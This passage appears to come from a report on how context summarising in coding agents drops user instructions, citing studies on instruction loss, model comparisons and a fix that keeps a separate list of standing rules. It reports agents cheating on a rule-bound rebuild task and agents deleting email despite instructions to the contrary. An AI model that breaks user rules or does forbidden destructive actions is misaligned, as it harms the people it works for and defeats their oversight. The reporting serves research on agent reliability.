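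Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found much better results in 44 real Claude Code sessions, where the summaries kept 81% of 269 instructions. The gap between the two studies may reflect different models, records and kinds of instruction. The kind of instruction clearly mattered in the real sessions:

| What the instruction was about | Lost in the next summary |
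|---|---|
| Features to build | 6% |
| How to work | 36% |
| What to leave alone or not do | 37% |

A model writing a summary may concentrate on what it needs to finish the job. It can often work out the required features from the files it has already written, but those files don't show that the person wanted to approve every change or had ruled out touching a particular folder. Salle and colleagues measured only what the summaries lost, not how often the agent then did something the person had forbidden.

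Repeated compaction makes the loss worse, because each new summary builds on the last. In another experiment, agents had to recreate a program under three rules: no copying, no internet access and no building on the original. On average, the first summary left out 0.9 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.9, although the prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. Across all their summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules, GPT-5.4 left out 1.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7.

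The cheating in some runs began before the first compaction, so losing the rules didn't explain it. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed when the researchers varied how early compaction happened. A benchmark that scores only the finished work can therefore miss that a model has lost an instruction about how to do the work.

Wang and colleagues tested a remedy in which a small model reads each message from the user and copies any standing instruction to a separate list, which the software adds to every summary. This preserved 90% to 95% of the instructions. When agents had to choose between two options, one of which broke the instruction, the share that chose correctly rose from about 54%, close to chance, to between 93% and 96%. Reading the user's messages took at most 13 seconds for a record of 100,000 tokens.

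Such a list would also need a way to remove instructions the person has withdrawn. An agent can still disobey an instruction that is in its context, as the 13 sessions with deletions show. For an action as damaging as deleting email, the software could block the command until the person confirms it, so that the requirement for approval doesn't depend on what the model remembers.
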